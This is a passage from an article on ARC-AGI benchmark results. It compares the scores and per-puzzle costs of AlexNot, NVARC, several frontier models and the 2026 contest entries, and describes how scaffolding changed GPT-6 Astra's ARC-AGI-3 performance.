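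Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025. According to NVIDIA, NVARC's developers generated many artificial puzzles beforehand and trained small models on them. The models then trained further on the few examples in each test puzzle. The combined system scored 31.53% on the contest's live leaderboard, higher than either system alone, but the three scores come from different sets of puzzles. According to the *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026), the live leaderboard uses a "semi-private" set, which outside companies may have seen when their models were tested on it, and the final ranking uses a fully private set.

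Other systems have since scored far higher. *Results*, from ARC Prize, which runs the tests, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November 2026, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%. The list doesn't include costs. Wizwand's *Reasoning on ARC-AGI public evaluation set V2* gives both scores and costs for the public puzzles as of April 2026. In this year's contest, four teams passed 85%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Contest entries may use $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents per puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

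| System | Puzzles | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Public | 13.33% | $0.000035 |
| NVARC, 2025 contest winner | Private | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| AlexNot with NVARC | Semi-private | 31.53% | Within the contest limit |
| Fields Model, 2026 contest winner | Private | 91.25% | Within the contest limit |
| Squeeze Evolve, cheaper version | Public | 97.5% | $5.93 |
| Confluence Lab | Public | 97.9% | $11.77 |
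| GPT-6.2 | Semi-private | 95.8% | Not listed |

AlexNot is more than 300,000 times cheaper per puzzle than Confluence Lab's system, but it leaves 87% of the puzzles unsolved. Its result shows that a small amount of well-chosen structure can solve some unfamiliar problems from a handful of examples at almost no cost, but not that hand-written structure can compete on the rest. The cost comparison excludes training the language models and the time people spent designing AlexNot's detectors.

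Symbols remain relevant to these puzzles despite the high scores. Confluence Lab's system works by writing and running code. On ARC-AGI-3, a newer test made of small games without instructions, GPT-6 Astra invented its own symbolic shorthand. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* quotes notes such as "retract10 to2", a planned change to one of a game's mechanisms. When the model could run code, it also wrote maze solvers and planners as it needed them, the kind of tools that Case and Danger had to supply to AlexNot by hand.

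Some prescribed structure around the model still made a large difference. With a minimal scaffold that carried forward only the notes Astra saved, its best score was 62.7%, in a run that cost about $26,000. With a scaffold that also preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long histories, Astra scored 99.9% for about $19,000.
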